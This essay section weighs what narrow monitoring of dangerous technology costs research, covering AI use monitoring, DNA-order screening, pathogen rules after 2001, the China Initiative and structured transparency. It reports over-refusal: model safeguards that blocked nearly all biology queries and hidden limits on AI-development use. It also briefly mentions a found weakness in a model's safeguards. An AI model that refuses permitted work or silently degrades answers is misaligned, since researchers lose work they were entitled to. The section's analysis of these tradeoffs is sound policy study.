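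## What narrower monitoring of dangerous technology costs research

Governments and companies can also monitor only what an attacker would need, such as expert help, computing power or a dangerous virus, rather than monitoring everyone. The United States has monitored work on dangerous pathogens this way since 1997, long enough for researchers to study the costs. AI companies added their own checks much more recently. The table lists the main kinds of narrower monitoring.

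| Check | People covered | Records | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use monitoring by AI companies | Everyone who uses the model | Prompts and answers | Software first, then staff of the AI company or its customer |
| Vetted access to the strongest models | People and organisations that apply | Identity and planned work | The AI company, sometimes with a government |
| Identity checks on computing customers | People who rent computing power | Name, address and payment details | The cloud company, and the government for very large jobs |
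| DNA-order screening | People who order synthetic DNA | The order and the customer's identity | The supplier, and the authorities if an order looks dangerous |

Of the narrower kinds of monitoring, monitoring how people use a service comes closest to mass surveillance. It is targeted because it covers one service for a stated reason, but if most adults in a country use that service, software examines what most of the population types into it.

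OpenAI bans accounts used for influence campaigns, and its reports on them give an idea of how much a company can see. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, so investigators could read the operators' own descriptions of the operation.

Checks on computing customers can reveal much less, because a cloud company can verify who is paying without looking at their work. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for large models at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A threshold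 that high puts almost no burden on academic science, but it would miss any dangerous model trained with less computing power.

Many companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily screened orders since 2009, when several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They look for sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that US pathogen law covers synthetic DNA only in part, so much still depends on the suppliers. Most biologists order ordinary genes and are unlikely to notice the checks, though a virologist may have to explain an order.

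### What biologists lost on Anthropic's strongest model

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that have applied for access to do beneficial work in those fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

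Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at the June launch that the safeguards on the first version, Fable 5, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But biologists lost almost all use of the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. An update in August cut these interruptions by about 85%, mainly for questions about health and basic biology, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

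That same month Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus, its next most capable line of models. By September the first biologists had access to Mythos 5.1 through a programme developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos at that stage. Biologists outside the US therefore had to wait longer for access, however harmless their work.

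Test scores suggest that a delay of this kind sets progress back by months rather than years. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and the later Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The loss is larger when Fable 5.2 passes a biology question to an older model, Opus 5. On a broader test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored about 75% and Opus 5 about 29%. Biologists can avoid some of that loss by choosing a newer Opus model themselves. None of these scores measures discoveries, so the effect on research is still unknown.

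Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing other frontier AI models, and at first it didn't tell users when the limits applied. It estimated that they affected 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later apologised and made the limits visible. A hidden limit can do more damage than an open refusal, because a researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it.

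### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, which no law prohibited (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). From 1997, American laboratories had to register before they shipped or received listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed two stricter laws. These made it a crime to possess select agents without a good reason, required laboratories that held them to register, and introduced background checks for staff.

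In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and compared the counts with research funding. They also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

| Research on | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
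|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

CMU Portugal, a research programme linked to the study, summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in cost, but research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

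Even those figures probably overstate how much the rules held back research. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the type of research funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. After the anthrax letters, the government greatly increased funding for research on potential weapons, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend much of it on buildings and training before it publishes more. *Klebsiella* is a poor guide to the effect of such a surge. These objections are sound, although Morse had helped design the original rules and worked for an agency that enforces them.

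Scientists published more anthrax and Ebola papers each year after the laws than before, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, although many didn't stay. Foreign collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. Dias and colleagues found this fall in collaboration in anthrax studies that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. The strictest rules didn't apply to those studies, so something else may have caused the fall, or scientists may have become cautious about anthrax in general.

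Interviews make it more plausible that the rules caused some of the lost efficiency. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she got clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they would train for it. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army has extra rules of its own, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter delays. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades.

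Researchers also worried about breaking the rules by accident. Prosecutors charged Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, with "unjustified possession of a select agent" after he kept some contaminated specimens while clearing out old samples. His supervisors said this was normal practice, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* The offence carried up to ten years in prison. Even so, 93% of researchers in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

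It is harder to tell whether the rules prevented an attack. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, but thefts may have been rare without the rules. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had probably come from a federal laboratory, and checks on outsiders do little to stop somebody who already has access.

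The rules reduced American research only slightly because they covered so few people. At the end of 2012, 13,171 people had approval to work with select agents, while the United States had roughly 1.3 million researchers. Even if every approved person had been a researcher and had lost three quarters of their output, American research would have shrunk by less than 1%. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's test, a loss of that size would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by slightly more than 1%. However, these people develop vaccines and treatments against the same pathogens, so slowing their work could also make an attack or a natural epidemic deadlier.

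### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to stop the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics, often for hiding Chinese funding or jobs rather than for spying. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of them, partly because many were abroad.

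The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, made its own inquiries. By early 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, the journal Science reported.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried people were probably more likely to reply, and without a similar survey from before 2018 we can't tell how much these fears had grown.

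The researchers also used the addresses on scientific papers to track who had moved. The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the rise sped up after 2018. Better jobs in China, the pandemic, tighter visa rules and growth in the number of Chinese scientists in America could explain some of the increase.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates, using difference-in-differences, that hostility towards China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Ethnically Chinese students also became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. But tensions were already rising two years before the China Initiative began, so the study can't show how much of the damage the initiative's prosecutions caused.

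*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examines the NIH inquiries by comparing American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the inquiries began, the output of scientists with Chinese partners fell relative to the others, especially when citations were taken into account. Fear is one explanation. Another is that scientists may lose data and skilled help if their Chinese partners withdraw.

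If scientists of Chinese descent produced a tenth of American research (a hypothetical share), a 2% to 6% fall in their output would reduce the total by 0.2% to 0.6%. The United States could lose more in the long run from departures, because a scientist who moves abroad takes decades of future work with them, though much of that work would still add to the world's knowledge.

The China Initiative was much narrower than mass surveillance, but it frightened many people it never investigated. Scientists can't avoid suspicion based on their ancestry the way a microbiologist can avoid the pathogen rules by studying a different organism. Narrow monitoring therefore does less harm when it applies clear rules to a material or activity than when it targets a group of people.

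### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means sharing the information needed to answer one question without exposing the rest. A bomb-sniffing dog does this fairly well, because the handler learns whether a bag might contain a bomb but nothing about its other contents.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) lists five requirements, which a DNA order can illustrate. The checker should not see the order (input privacy), and nobody should be able to work out the order from the result (output privacy). The customer should not be able to submit a false order for checking (input verification), and both sides should be able to confirm that the check ran correctly (output verification). The people involved must also agree on who may change what is checked or see the result (flow governance).

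SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers free screening of this kind. Its system compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of hazards, so a firm can have an order checked without showing the foundation a valuable design. This removes one drawback of monitoring, the risk of leaking trade secrets.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly narrows monitoring. The company's software still analyses conversations for serious misuse, but customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide staff to handle those alerts. Anthropic has to rely on customers to act on them.

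These methods suit questions with exact answers, such as whether a DNA sequence matches one on a list. Deciding whether a chemist's questions are part of a plot takes judgement, and encryption doesn't make that judgement more accurate. Running a large AI model on encrypted text has also been far slower than running it on unencrypted text.

It is also unclear whether structured transparency would make people less cautious. Most users can't check the mathematics, so they have to take someone's word that the system runs only the permitted query. If they don't believe it, they may still avoid the same topics. A useful experiment would place similar groups of researchers under ordinary or private monitoring and compare what they were willing to ask.

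### Models that anyone can download

AI companies can monitor only the models they run themselves. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. Even with online models, an attacker can split the work among different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people the company investigates sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation.

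Restricting one company's model may also achieve little if other models can do the same work. In June 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a weakness in Fable's safeguards. According to DIGIT, Anthropic replied that other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Moonshot had released earlier Kimi models for anyone to download.

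This objection is strong against relying on use monitoring alone, but weaker against checks on physical materials, because a DNA supplier can examine an order whichever AI model helped the customer write it. Use monitoring can still delay misuse if the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that companies control. The delay is shorter the faster open models catch up, and the monitoring burdens honest biologists in the meantime.

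### How monitoring can widen

The original list of select agents had 42 entries, chosen mainly for their danger to people. By 2015 it had 65. Almost all the growth came from diseases that affect only animals or plants, which Congress had added in 2002. Morse writes that the main concerns with these were economic harm and international trade, so rules meant to prevent mass death also came to protect farm exports. The rules first covered shipments, then possession as well, and later required continuing assessments of staff who handled the 13 most dangerous agents. This last requirement partly narrowed the monitoring, because it put the heaviest demands on a fifth of the list.

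Anthropic says that from 9 June 2026 it required 30 days of data storage for Fable, even for organisations whose arrangements had ruled out storage. Banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't use the models on those terms, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By September the company had designed new safeguards with more than 100 customers and had let eligible customers use the models without storage in the meantime. Users on consumer plans got no such exemption, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

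Governments may want access to whatever companies keep. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now exists alongside "potential government visibility", because the 30-day period matches one in a White House order. The match is weak evidence, since the order asks companies to share new models, not users' conversations. But the concern remains even without the order, because a court can demand records a company has stored but not ones it has deleted.

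The Patriot Act of 2001, one of the two laws that tightened the pathogen rules, is a clearer warning of how monitoring powers can widen. It allowed investigators to demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. In 2006 a secret court accepted this as grounds for the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the practice in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks revealed it. The pathogen rules also widened, but through published laws and lists that scientists could read and challenge.
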